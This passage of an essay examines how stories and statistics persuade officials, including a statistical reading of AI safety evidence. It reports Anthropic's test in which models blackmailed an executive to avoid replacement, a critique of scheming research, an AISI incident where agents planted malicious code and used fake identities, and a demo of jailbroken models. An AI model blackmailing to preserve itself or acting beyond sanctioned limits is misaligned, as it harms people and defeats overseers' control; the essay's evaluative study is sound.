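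Longer studies made a different comparison. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that compared a narrative with non-narrative material, such as a brochure giving reasons. Narratives had an advantage of 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 at follow-up, which came one to 180 days later (62 on average). This is encouraging, but 12 of the 14 studies were about health. Narratives also had no reliable advantage at either time in changing beliefs, which Graeber and colleagues measured.

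Oschatz and Marker concluded that a story's advantage persists, partly because it shrank by only 0.002 standard deviations a day. But over 60 days that adds up to 0.12, most of the average advantage. At that rate the advantage would reach zero after roughly five months. Fourteen studies are too few to estimate the rate well, and they don't show that the advantage lasts indefinitely.

A committee differs from the participants in other ways. Its members may care much more about fraud than anyone cares about a fictional restaurant. They will vote rather than estimate a percentage, and they will hear from constituents, banks and party whips first. Most importantly, Graeber and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted writing the information down. Committee members usually have the briefing in a folder, so an adviser could undo much of the forgetting by showing them the rate again on the morning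 of the vote.

### Stories and numbers together

The adviser could also put both Mrs Hale's story and the median loss in the same note. A minister who has read only her story might assume that victims typically lose something like £9,000. Adding the median of £1,800 would make the story less alarming and the minister's belief more accurate. In the Rokia experiment, adding statistics to her story removed most of its advantage in donations. Beliefs about fraud can be checked, but a donation has no correct size, so that experiment can't show whether the statistics spoiled people's response or corrected it.

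A number can correct a story only if the reader uses the number. *How anxiety leads to suboptimal decisions under risky choice situations* (Yang, Saini and Freling, 2015) links anxiety to anecdotal bias, the overuse of an anecdote even when more reliable statistics are available. If the paper is right, numbers will be least effective at correcting the stories that frighten people most. An adviser who expects an anxious audience may therefore need to do more than print the number underneath the story.

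One possibility is to make the number itself easier to remember. In another experiment, Graeber and colleagues gave people a statistic and asked them to imagine a typical review. This made no difference to their immediate estimates, but the statistic kept more of its influence the next day because the imagined details gave people something distinctive to remember. A fraud briefing could similarly present the rate with a victim who lost about £1,800, in place of Mrs Hale. Nobody has tested this on a policy briefing, but it is worth trying because it would make the rate more memorable without exaggerating the typical loss. Local figures might also help, given what Choi and colleagues found about attitudes.

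Bartsch, Bürgel and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Testimonials and Empathy in Environmental Risk Communication*, tested the effect of adding stories to information. They showed 809 German homeowners a government video about storm or hail damage. Every version had about four minutes of facts and advice, and some also had about 30 seconds of testimony from people whose homes had been damaged.

The testimonials increased empathy only slightly, from 3.19 to 3.35 on a five-point scale. They had no significant overall effect on viewers' perceived risk, intention to protect their homes or willingness to recommend the website. The estimates for perceived risk were slightly negative. Under Freling's rule, anecdotes should be more persuasive for a threat like damage to one's own home, but this wasn't a direct test of the rule because nobody saw the testimonials without the information.

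Viewers who felt more empathy did perceive more risk, and Bartsch and colleagues estimated from this that the testimonials had a small positive effect through empathy. That estimate has the same weakness as the mediation analysis by Ward's team, because viewers who already feared for their own homes may have sympathised more. In the same analysis, people who had seen the testimonials perceived less risk to their homes than people who felt the same level of empathy but had not seen them. Some viewers may have noticed how their own house differed from the wrecked one, but the experiment did not examine this. Bartsch and colleagues suggest that a longer statement from one person might work better than short clips of several people.

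### Stories about the reader's own life

If people respond more to stories about risks that affect them, a communicator could try writing the audience into the story. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *The As-If Machine*. Their system asks a person about their circumstances, uses a language model to start a story about an invented event in that person's life, and suggests phrases as the person continues it.

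In the first of two experiments, with 1,007 people, participants who used the system on the policy topic wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical research training. In the second, with 894 people, participants in the equivalent group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. In each experiment, one comparison group read a story by an expert on the same topic, and the other used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

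Writing a personal story made both risks feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Attitudes to policy changed less consistently. Support for satellite cybersecurity was 0.54 standard deviations higher among people who wrote a personal story than among those who read the expert's. Support for science funding was only 0.16 standard deviations higher, and did not differ significantly from support among people who had written about something irrelevant.

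Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. In the first experiment, attitudes changed more among people who knew little about the subject. The explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the team also changed the attitude questions between the experiments. If it is correct, personalised stories might change opinions more about an obscure AI risk, such as a failure in a software supplier that many banks share, than about AI and jobs. The experiments had no group that received only statistics, so they can't show whether a personal story works better than a number. They also measured everything immediately, so they can't show whether the effects would last until a vote.

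Specific details made the stories harder for some people to believe. The 14-month wait helped some participants picture the consequences of the cuts, but others found it unbelievable, and one participant called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Of the 78 people who made a substantive criticism of the satellite exercise, 29 said it was implausible. The exercise still changed attitudes on average, but a sceptical official who rejects one detail may have an excuse to reject the whole story.

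Some participants became absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy. This problem accounted for 12.8 per cent of the criticisms in the first experiment, where one participant had thought more about "science funding in my own life" than about science funding in general. In the second experiment, 16.7 per cent of the criticisms were that the story described personal disruption without explaining how the attack had caused it or how cybersecurity policy could prevent it. Only 13 of the 298 people who wrote about satellites made this criticism, but that may be an underestimate because the team learned of the problem only from people who noticed it. Someone imagining how to get home without a working phone may not notice that the story no longer mentions the policy.

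## How much should one demonstration change a careful person's mind?

Most of the experiments so far measured how much a message moved people, but few could show whether it moved them by the right amount. When a report says that an AI system misbehaved in a test, anyone can estimate how much a belief should change. The estimate depends heavily on how many times the testers tried, which such reports often omit.

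### One case and the number of attempts

Suppose a laboratory reports that its AI system gave an operator a false account of what the system had done. This shows that an AI system can do this on its own, unless the researchers misread the transcript or somebody told the system to lie.

Suppose an official starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the behaviour is common (10 per cent of runs) and an 80 per cent chance that it is rare (0.1 per cent of runs). To update, the official multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 4 by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the behaviour is common divided by its probability if the behaviour is rare.

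| What the official learns | Chance of this if the rate is 0.1% | Chance of this if the rate is 10% | Likelihood ratio | New probability that the behaviour is common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A case on the first and only run | 0.1% | 10% | 100 | 96% |
| At least one case in 100 runs | 9.5% | almost 100% | about 10.5 | 72% |
| At least one case in 2,000 runs | 86% | almost 100% | about 1.16 | 22% |

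Even a behaviour that occurs in only one run in 1,000 has about an 86 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^2000) of appearing at least once in 2,000 runs. The report was therefore likely under both hypotheses and does little to distinguish between them.

If nobody discloses the number of runs, the official has to guess it. Suppose one run and 2,000 runs seem equally likely. The ratio is then (0.1 + 1) / (0.001 + 0.865), or about 1.27, which raises the official's estimate only from 20 to 24 per cent. So a reasonable suspicion that the team tried thousands of times removes most of the case's value as evidence of frequency, even if the suspicion is wrong.

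The words "at least" matter here, because exactly one case in 2,000 runs would be strong evidence that the behaviour is rare. A 10 per cent rate would have produced about 200 cases. So the same alarming transcript can raise or lower the official's estimate, depending on the count reported with it.

### Rare behaviour on a large scale

A low rate of harm can still mean many cases when a system is widely used. If a system does something harmful in one conversation in a million, a billion conversations will produce about 1,000 cases. A test of 2,000 runs would have only a 0.2 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the test finds nothing, it rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 0.15 per cent, which would still allow up to about 1.5 million cases in a billion conversations.

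These multiplications assume that ordinary conversations resemble the test runs, which they may not. The harm per case matters too, since 1,000 successful frauds do far more damage than 1,000 rude replies. But before dismissing a behaviour seen once in a million runs as too rare to matter, an official should ask how many conversations the public will have with the system.

### The blackmail test

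In 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed in the technical document published with its Claude 4 models that one of them had blackmailed a supervisor in a simulated office. The blogger Simon Willison called this one of the document's most entertaining details and noted that it attracted a lot of media attention. At that stage, most of the public had only this anecdote as evidence.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* later reported the rates. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies the role of an email assistant at a fictional firm. In the main version, they told the model to serve American interests. The emails then revealed that the firm was abandoning that goal, that an executive planned to replace the assistant the same day, and that he was having an affair. The emails also implied that colleagues had already failed to change his mind and that nobody who could overrule him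 was reachable. Another version removed the conflict over goals but kept the threat of replacement. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model.

| Model | Blackmail rate with goal conflict and threat | Blackmail rate with threat only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
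| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. VentureBeat reported that leading models had blackmail rates between 65 and 96 per cent, but five of the 16 models had rates outside that range.

These are much better data than one transcript. Ninety-six cases in 100 runs put the rate for Claude Opus 4 in this scenario somewhere between about 90 and 98 per cent. The selection happened earlier, when the researchers wrote the scenario. They revised the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models, Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4, more likely to misbehave. A high rate for those two is partly a product of that search, in the same way that a single case can be a product of 2,000 runs. The figures for the other 14 models are less open to this objection,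 since nobody tuned the prompts to them, and most were still high. (Llama needed a small addition to the prompt before it blackmailed in 12 per cent of runs.)

To estimate real-world risk from the test, an official needs to know how often an assistant will face such a dilemma. If that happens once in ten million tasks and the assistant blackmails someone every time, a billion tasks would produce about 100 cases of blackmail. Anthropic measured how often models blackmail once the dilemma arises, and extra runs would not show how often it arises. The company acknowledged that it had forced a choice between failure and harm, and that placing the affair and the replacement so close together may have prompted models to use whatever they were given.

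One further experiment offers weak evidence that an artificial setting lowers the rate of harmful behaviour, although critics of contrived tests usually assume that it raises the rate. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting, and ran the scenario 500 times. It blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was in an evaluation. But the researchers did not assign these conclusions at random, so the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour.

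### The ape-language critique

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticised this whole line of research. They worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. They compared research on "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

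A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers recorded the most impressive moments without working out how many such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously cueing the signs they hoped to see, and funding for the field collapsed after he published.

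The critique's first premise is that much of the evidence for scheming is anecdotal. Summerfield and colleagues cite the well-known story that OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker and falsely told him it was blind. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing for the model. The prompts are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much the researcher hinted. A defender could reply that one example is enough for someone worried about the worst case. Summerfield and colleagues answer with an analogy to a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One such call can't show whether the player cheats or made a mistake, and they say researchers likewise have to repeat an observation before inferring a tendency.

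Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different claims. One clean example shows that a system can produce a behaviour, but not that it tends to. The GPT-4 story isn't clean enough to show that the model would have produced the plan without help.

The next premise is that many studies lack a proper comparison. In one, the researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, then reported that the models could underperform strategically. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model only following instructions would do the same. This premise applies to some studies but not to the blackmail test, which had a control version without threats or conflicting goals. Summerfield and colleagues accept that not all their criticisms apply to every paper, and they praise a different Anthropic study for its controls.

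Their third premise is that researchers have no agreed theory of what would count as scheming, so a frightening cover story can substitute for one. They imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert but is also given information that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between the two. They argue that many reports of models resisting shutdown have the same structure and only sound worse. They object that the blackmail test blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

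In the threat-only runs, several models blackmailed the executive without having been told to pursue any goal. When the prompt prohibited using personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4 still did so in 37 per cent of runs, down from 96. These results are hard to describe as plain obedience, although the models may still have been continuing the sort of story that the emails suggested. The reason for the blackmail may matter less to an official deciding whether to give such a system unsupervised access to email than to a psychologist, because the executive would receive the same threat either way. It would still matter for choosing a remedy, since better instructions might fix the problem if the model was misapplying the ones it had.

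The last premise concerns language. Summerfield and colleagues counted 137 uses of "pretending" or related words in one preprint. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence in real life. The comparison is a good reason not to infer a lasting motive from one scenario. But it doesn't change the measured rates, because a count of threatening emails doesn't depend on what the researchers call them.

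Summerfield and colleagues conclude from these premises that the studies can't support strong claims in either direction about whether current systems scheme. They explicitly do not conclude that scheming is impossible or unlikely. They also concede that their analogy fails in one respect. AI systems, unlike chimpanzees, improve every few months, so researchers may sometimes have to publish before running every control.

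They consider the objection that people should accept weaker evidence of scheming because its consequences could be catastrophic, and reply that importance must not affect how anyone assesses evidence. That seems right about belief, but it doesn't settle what to do. If a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a £100 million loss, it is worth buying whenever the loss has more than a 1 per cent chance of happening. An official can therefore act on a possibility they consider improbable without pretending that the evidence for it is strong.

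### Ten runs out of 122

A year after the critique, AISI reported an alarming case of its own. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of these runs, directed at real people and organisations on the open internet. In the most serious case, an AI agent (a model that can act by itself) tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it. A human reviewer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

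The overall rate was 8 per cent of runs, but it varied widely by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

The 43 runs of Mythos 5 weren't fully independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent, so they are much weaker evidence than 19 separate confirmations would be. If the runs had been independent, the model's true rate under these conditions would probably lie between 11 and 35 per cent, but the real uncertainty is wider than that.

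The testing conditions limit how far the rate applies elsewhere. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly implied that there was no permitted way to solve the challenge, a situation that Anthropic's researchers had set up deliberately. Some agents misbehaved even with workable instructions, so the mistake can't fully explain the behaviour. AISI says that it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or be certain when the agent was treating its targets as real.

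Even so, part of the 2025 critique doesn't apply to this incident. Nobody wrote the scenario to elicit deception or told the agents to deceive, and AISI published the number of runs. But there was no planned comparison. All 122 runs had open internet access and lacked filters, so they can't show how much either condition contributed.

Newspapers and websites naturally led with the worst behavior. The summary line of Stanciuc's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (2026) singled out the attempt to trick a human. Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026) opened with the fake identities, but went on to report the 10 runs out of 122 and the unusual conditions. A reader who stopped at the opening would have learned only that such behavior had occurred at least once. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol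 Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* gave the full counts near the top.

The worst case is also a poor guide to the typical one. If 19 actions were drawn independently from the same range of severity, the worst would on average be more serious than 95 per cent of all such actions. With 199 draws, the figure would be 99.5 per cent. So a longer test will tend to produce a more frightening worst case even if the system is no more dangerous.

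### When the teller chooses the case

A careful reader can allow for how a case was selected if they know who selected it and why. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) models this as a sender who sees several true cases and passes one on to a receiver who has to act. The sender can't invent anything, but may want the receiver to do more, or less, than the full evidence warrants. The more their aims differ, the more extreme the case the sender chooses.

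A rational receiver expects a biased sender to choose an extreme case and discounts it accordingly. The bias therefore need not deceive anyone, but it still destroys information, because an extreme case reveals less about ordinary ones. The receiver may do better with a like-minded sender who has seen few cases than with a partisan who has seen many. If the sender can commit in advance to a rule for choosing a case, the best rule is to pick the most representative one. Researchers can make a similar commitment through pre-registration, by announcing before a test how many runs they will make and which results they will publish. Summerfield and colleagues recommend this practice for other reasons as well.

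Bardhi and Bobkova (2026) show in *Anecdotes or Statistics?* that an advocate with nothing to hide should not always prefer statistics, even when the audience is perfectly rational. In their model, an advocate wants sceptical citizens to support a policy and chooses between evidence about one person and an average over many. People with similar demographic characteristics can expect similar outcomes, so others can learn something about their own outcomes from one person's result.

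Bardhi and Bobkova describe two opposing effects. The umbrella effect is that everyone responds more strongly to the average than to one person's outcome. The wild-card effect is that one person's outcome has a better chance of being good enough to win over a sceptic, because it varies more than an average does.

As an example with invented figures, suppose the population consists of many age groups, and each citizen expects the bank-transfer delays to leave them £10 a year worse off, with a standard deviation of £20. Before seeing any results, the advocate must choose whether to publish the result for one 75-year-old in a trial or the average for everyone.

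Every citizen raises their own estimate by £1 for each £1 that the national average exceeds expectations. For each £1 that the 75-year-old's result exceeds expectations, other pensioners raise theirs by 90p and 25-year-olds by only 20p. The average is therefore stronger evidence for everybody. But suppose its standard deviation is only £10. Citizens will be persuaded only if the average is at least £10 better than expected, which has a 16 per cent chance. Other pensioners will be persuaded by the 75-year-old's result if it is at least about £11 better than expected, which has a 29 per cent chance because individual results vary so much.

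An advocate who needs to persuade only the pensioners should choose the 75-year-old, but one who also needs to persuade the 25-year-olds should choose the average. A single pensioner would have to do £50 better than expected to persuade the 25-year-olds, and the chance of that is 0.6 per cent. This matches Bardhi and Bobkova's general result that an anecdote works better when the advocate needs agreement from a sufficiently narrow group. If the advocate can choose which group to average over, the best evidence is a local statistic, such as an average for pensioners alone. In the invented example, that average would persuade pensioners about 30 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the single case.

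Nobody in this example makes a mistake. Most of the time the 75-year-old's result isn't good enough, and some pensioners become even more sceptical. This doesn't hurt the advocate, because those pensioners were going to oppose the delays anyway.

In related work, Bardhi and Bobkova also ask which single case an advocate should choose. The supplemental appendix to *The Power of Anecdotes* gives the updating rule for outcomes that either happen or don't:

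Pr(k happens | j happened) = p_k + cov(j, k) / p_j

Here p_j and p_k are the starting probabilities of the two outcomes, and cov(j, k), their covariance, measures how much they tend to occur together. Suppose two AI systems each have a 10 per cent chance of failing a safety test, and the correlation between their results is 0.3. If one fails, the other's chance of failing rises to 37 per cent. If the one that failed had started with a 50 per cent chance of failing, with the same correlation, the other's chance would rise only to 19 per cent. A surprising failure is more persuasive, but the advocate is less likely to get one. Bardhi and Bobkova describe this as a trade-off between rarity and reach, where reach is how closely a case is related to others. They warn that the advocate's best anecdote may be quite different from the most informative one.

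The model's invented citizens judge a policy by what it would do for them personally. Ministers are supposed to judge it for everyone, so the average is more relevant to them, whatever they respond to in practice. The model also requires the advocate to choose the evidence before knowing what it will show. A live demonstration of voice cloning meets that condition if the adviser runs it once in front of the minister and accepts the result, but a recording picked from 50 rehearsals does not.

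## Are officials swayed by vivid cases?

Most of these experiments tested students, donors and online volunteers, but a few researchers have tested politicians and their officials directly. Politicians may handle anecdotes better than the usual participants because they tend to be well educated, they regularly receive statistical reports, and many have staff to check claims. But they also constantly hear personal stories from constituents, lobbyists and friends, and the people who contact them aren't a random sample of the public.

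### One patient against a complaint rate

Cruz (2025), in *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites*, surveyed about 300 elected politicians in Chile, 93 per cent of them local. In the main experiment, the politicians read a short text about Jorge, who had just been treated at a public hospital. In one version, the staff had treated him badly and he would never go back, but the hospital reported that about 1 per cent of users complained. In the other, he was delighted, but the hospital reported that about 20 per cent of users complained. The politicians then rated the hospital from 1 to 10.

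Anyone who trusted the percentages should have preferred the first hospital. If each hospital treated 1,000 people, the first would have 10 complaints and the second 200, and Jorge is only one patient in either case. But the politicians preferred the second hospital, rating it 6.8 on average and the first 4.3, a difference of roughly one standard deviation.

Cruz's conclusion that politicians consistently ignore statistics goes beyond what this design can show. The story and the percentage pointed in opposite directions, so the gap of 2.5 points is the effect of the story minus the effect of the percentage. The story's effect could have been 2.5 points if the percentage had none, or 4.5 points if the percentage had an effect of 2. Cruz acknowledges that, without a control group, the experiment can only show which kind of evidence was stronger when the two conflicted.

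The politicians also had some reasons to discount the percentages. The figures came from the hospital itself, and unhappy patients don't always complain. About 17 per cent of Chilean patients are dissatisfied with their treatment, so 20 per cent may have looked normal. The story also always came before the percentages. These points might explain why the percentages had little influence, but they don't justify giving one patient so much weight.

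It is less clear that vividness caused the result. Cruz attributes it partly to emotion, but the text included no photograph, age or details of Jorge's illness, and the analysis includes no measure of what the politicians felt. They may instead have assumed that Jorge was a typical patient.

Cruz gave the same text to 1,325 members of the public. Their ratings were similar to the politicians' after the good story. After the bad one, the public gave the hospital 4.8, the most educated members of the public gave it 5.0, and the politicians gave it 4.3. The comparison was not pre-registered, and the gap between the politicians and the public as a whole was not significant at the usual threshold (p = .07), but there is no sign that the anecdote swayed politicians less than the public.

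In a second experiment, the politicians read about either one man's complaint against the tax service or the percentage of users who complained. Later in the survey they wrote down what they remembered, and coders scored the answers from 0 (nothing relevant) to 2 (specific). Answers averaged 0.79 for the man's complaint and 0.59 for the percentage. This agrees with Graeber and colleagues' finding about memory, although the delay here lasted only part of a survey. A third experiment found no significant effect of quoting a person in a news headline. About 80 per cent of the politicians chose to read about drought instead of wildfires, whichever headline quoted a victim.

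### A story that needed a map

The politicians didn't know Jorge's hospital, so they had little else to go on. Legislators usually know more about a policy, and often have an opinion on it before they hear a story. Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015), in *How Narrative Focus and a Statistical Map Shape Health Policy Support*, ran an experiment on food deserts, poor neighbourhoods without a supermarket nearby, with 496 American state legislators. Some read about Jason, a real Philadelphia boy trying to lose weight in such a neighbourhood. Others read a closely matched story about the city's children in general. Half of each group also saw a map of food deserts across the United States, and a control group read nothing.

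The legislators who read a story listed up to three thoughts about it. All of them then used a five-point scale to rate several policies, including grants to help independent shops sell healthy food.

| Message | Counterarguments per legislator | Thoughts purely about social causes or remedies | Support for grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason's story | 0.46 | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Jason's story and map | 0.22 | 1.33 | 3.35 |
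| Community story | 0.19 | 1.27 | 3.61 |
| Community story and map | 0.22 | 1.25 | 3.34 |
| No message | – | – | 3.24 |

Without the map, Jason's story produced about twice as many counterarguments as any other message. One legislator wrote, "I doubt the location of a supermarket is going to fix Jason's problem." Adding the map removed the excess, but adding it to the community story made almost no difference to readers' thoughts. Niederdeppe and colleagues had predicted this interaction between the map and the type of story. A story about one boy invites the replies that he is unusual or should eat less, and a map showing the same problem across the country makes the first reply harder to defend.

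The results for policy support are less clear. The interaction for grants was significant (p = .04), but only half of it came from the map raising support after Jason's story. The other half came from the map lowering support after the community story, which the explanation about counterarguments doesn't predict. Neither change was large enough on its own to rule out chance, and none of the four messages produced significantly more support than no message at all. The study is therefore decent evidence about what an individual story makes legislators think, but only weak evidence about how to win their votes.

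The finding about counterarguments should still concern anyone planning to use a case like Mrs Hale's. Many Americans blame individuals for their obesity, and people may blame fraud victims in a similar way. A minister who reads only her story may wonder why she didn't hang up and ring her grandson. Learning that fraudsters tricked 4,800 people in a year would make her mistake look less peculiar.

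### Which emails did legislators open up?

One large experiment with politicians did concern AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails contained a narrative, some contained expert information, and the control emails only described the organisation. Compared with the control emails, narratives increased engagement by 34 per cent and expert information by 28 per cent. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective.

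Engagement here meant clicking on links and registering for or attending a webinar, so the experiment measured attention and can't show whether anyone changed their mind. The narratives also weren't all about victims. One concerned Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, but another was about competition between the United States and China, according to Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). The experiment's great advantage over the surveys is that the offices did not first have to agree to take part. Only 7 per cent of the legislators whom Niederdeppe's team invited completed the survey, and about 11 per cent of the Chilean politicians whom Cruz contacted gave usable answers.

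Statistics may attract politicians more than news stories do. *Why Politicians Click* summarises a study in which Senninger and Seeberg offered elected and aspiring politicians several kinds of information, including news stories and statistics about a problem. The politicians were most interested in statistics and public opinion.

### Do officials reward better evidence?

Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases* describes the most encouraging result. Daniel Bergan and three colleagues showed 232 elected local officials in the United States real evidence about policies such as rent control and cash assistance. Strong evidence, from several studies with large samples, raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale. Weak evidence, from a single small study or an anecdotal report, barely changed it. For cash assistance, the weak evidence was a local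 news story about one programme in Birmingham, Alabama.

This experiment and the Chilean one tested different judgments, which may explain why their results look opposite. The Chilean politicians judged one hospital, about which a patient does know something, while the Americans judged whole policies. Bergan's team also took its evidence from real sources, so the strong and weak versions probably differed in more than rigour, much as the two Rokia letters differed in more than the number of victims. For example, a review of many studies may report a clearer result than a news story, as well as a more reliable one.

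*Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors from six Western democracies. These politicians treated correlations, imprecise estimates and convenience samples (people chosen because they were easy to reach) as less informative. But their statistical literacy was basic, and most still treated unreliable evidence as informative. When the reported effect was large, weak evidence persuaded them as much as strong evidence did. More professionalised politicians were no better at judging evidence.

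Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, found a similar pattern in a survey of 1,713 American local government employees, run from Harvard in November 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the features of the options people choose between to estimate how much each feature matters. Each participant saw four pairs of invented programmes to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout, and said which programme in each pair, if any, they would recommend.

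| Difference between programmes | Increase in chance of recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | 28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | 8.9 |
| Low instead of high cost | 5.7 |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 |
| Sample of 5,000 instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | 2.2 (not significant) |

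Participants gave sample size little weight, which is hard to defend. Suppose 6 per cent of renters face eviction, as in the imaginary city where the housing programmes were set. If a useless programme is tried on 20 renters, there is a 29 per cent chance of no evictions (0.94^20), and its managers could truthfully report a fall of 100 per cent. With 5,000 renters, that chance is practically zero. A large effect in a tiny sample should therefore make an official suspicious. Participants instead rated programmes with large effects as better evaluated, even though the computer had assigned the effects and the evaluation methods independently.

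Spohn and colleagues asked some participants which programme they would pilot and others which they would implement, and the results did not differ. This counts against defending their choices on the grounds that a promising result justifies a small trial even when the evidence is poor.

The wording of the number mattered too. In the imaginary city, a fall of half a standard deviation equals a fall of 1.5 percentage points, or 25 per cent. Describing a large effect as a percentage change made people over 10 points more likely to recommend the programme than either of the other forms. So replacing an anecdote with a statistic doesn't remove the problem, because a statistic can also be striking. An official who hears that an AI model blackmailed someone in 96 per cent of runs may respond to the 96 and pay little attention to how the researchers built the scenario. This extrapolation from social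 programmes to safety tests seems fairly safe.

Only 2.5 per cent of these participants held elected office, so the results are better evidence about the staff who prepare recommendations than about the politicians who vote on them. Spohn and colleagues also received responses from only 0.7 per cent of the people they emailed.

### Why people who ask for statistics still respond to stories

An official can sincerely say they want rigorous evidence and then follow an anecdote. Cruz cites a 2016 study by Asmus Olsen in which members of the public responded to stories even when they said they preferred to learn about a problem from statistics. A preference for statistics affects what people look for, as in Senninger and Seeberg's study, but it has less effect on what they remember when they have to decide. The memory experiments suggest they will more often remember the story.

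Recognising weak evidence is also a different skill from discounting it. The European politicians could tell to some extent that a correlation was less informative than an experiment, but this did not reduce the correlation's influence when the effect was large. Discounting evidence also requires asking how far it should change one's opinion, which few briefings prompt readers to do. Some officials may also overstate their interest in rigour because it is the respectable answer. That would explain a gap between what they say and what persuades them, but not why they remember stories better.

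### The briefing of April 2026

Watching an AI system do something alarming is different for politicians from reading two sentences about a hospital. On 22 April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and a counterterrorism research centre at the Department of Homeland Security held a closed-door briefing open to every member of the House of Representatives. Members could question several American and foreign AI models that lacked their usual safeguards. The organisers concealed the models' names.

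The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reprints Politico's account. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, told reporters he had asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Gabe Evans said models without safeguards had answered questions about making a nuclear bomb. A research centre had also asked two models to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington, and only the one without safeguards gave instructions, while the other refused.

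According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), members said the briefing gave them new urgency about regulating AI. August Pfluger called what he had seen "very scary" and wanted guardrails. Andy Ogles, who chairs the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, found it "rather frightening" that most of the tools were easy to obtain, and said Congress was "light years behind".

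Members typed some of the questions themselves, so the organisers had not picked every example in advance. The two models also showed that safeguards can determine whether a model refuses or answers. But a fast answer may be wrong, incomplete or no more useful than a web search, and a politician is badly placed to judge instructions for a nuclear bomb. The session couldn't show how many people try to use such models for violence, or how many would succeed.

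It was also unusually personal, because some of the imagined victims were members of Congress. Freling's rule would therefore predict a strong reaction whether or not the underlying risk is large.

Neither Politico nor Axios reported any action resulting from the briefing. Axios mentioned that Garbarino had been discussing AI with Jay Obernolte, who introduced a bill for a federal AI framework within days, but it did not connect the bill to the briefing, and legislators rarely draft a national framework in a week. The committee did more work on AI afterwards. GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reports that Anthropic demonstrated its Mythos model at a committee session in May. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) describes witnesses who wanted the country to develop and deploy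 AI securely to stay ahead of cyber threats, and mentions an investigation, begun in April, into the risks of Chinese models. Ogles wrote to OpenAI in August, but the House Committee on Homeland Security Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026) attributes that letter to a real security breach.

The members' comments are poor evidence that the demonstration changed their minds. Nobody recorded their opinions beforehand, and there was no comparison group of similar members who read a written summary or received no briefing. Members chose whether to attend, so many of those who came were probably already worried. The four quoted in the reports are all Republicans, and two hold leading positions on the committee that hosted the event. Journalists tend to print the most alarmed remarks, and members who left unimpressed had little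 reason to stop and comment. Politicians speaking to the press may also want to look alert to a threat, whatever they privately think of it.

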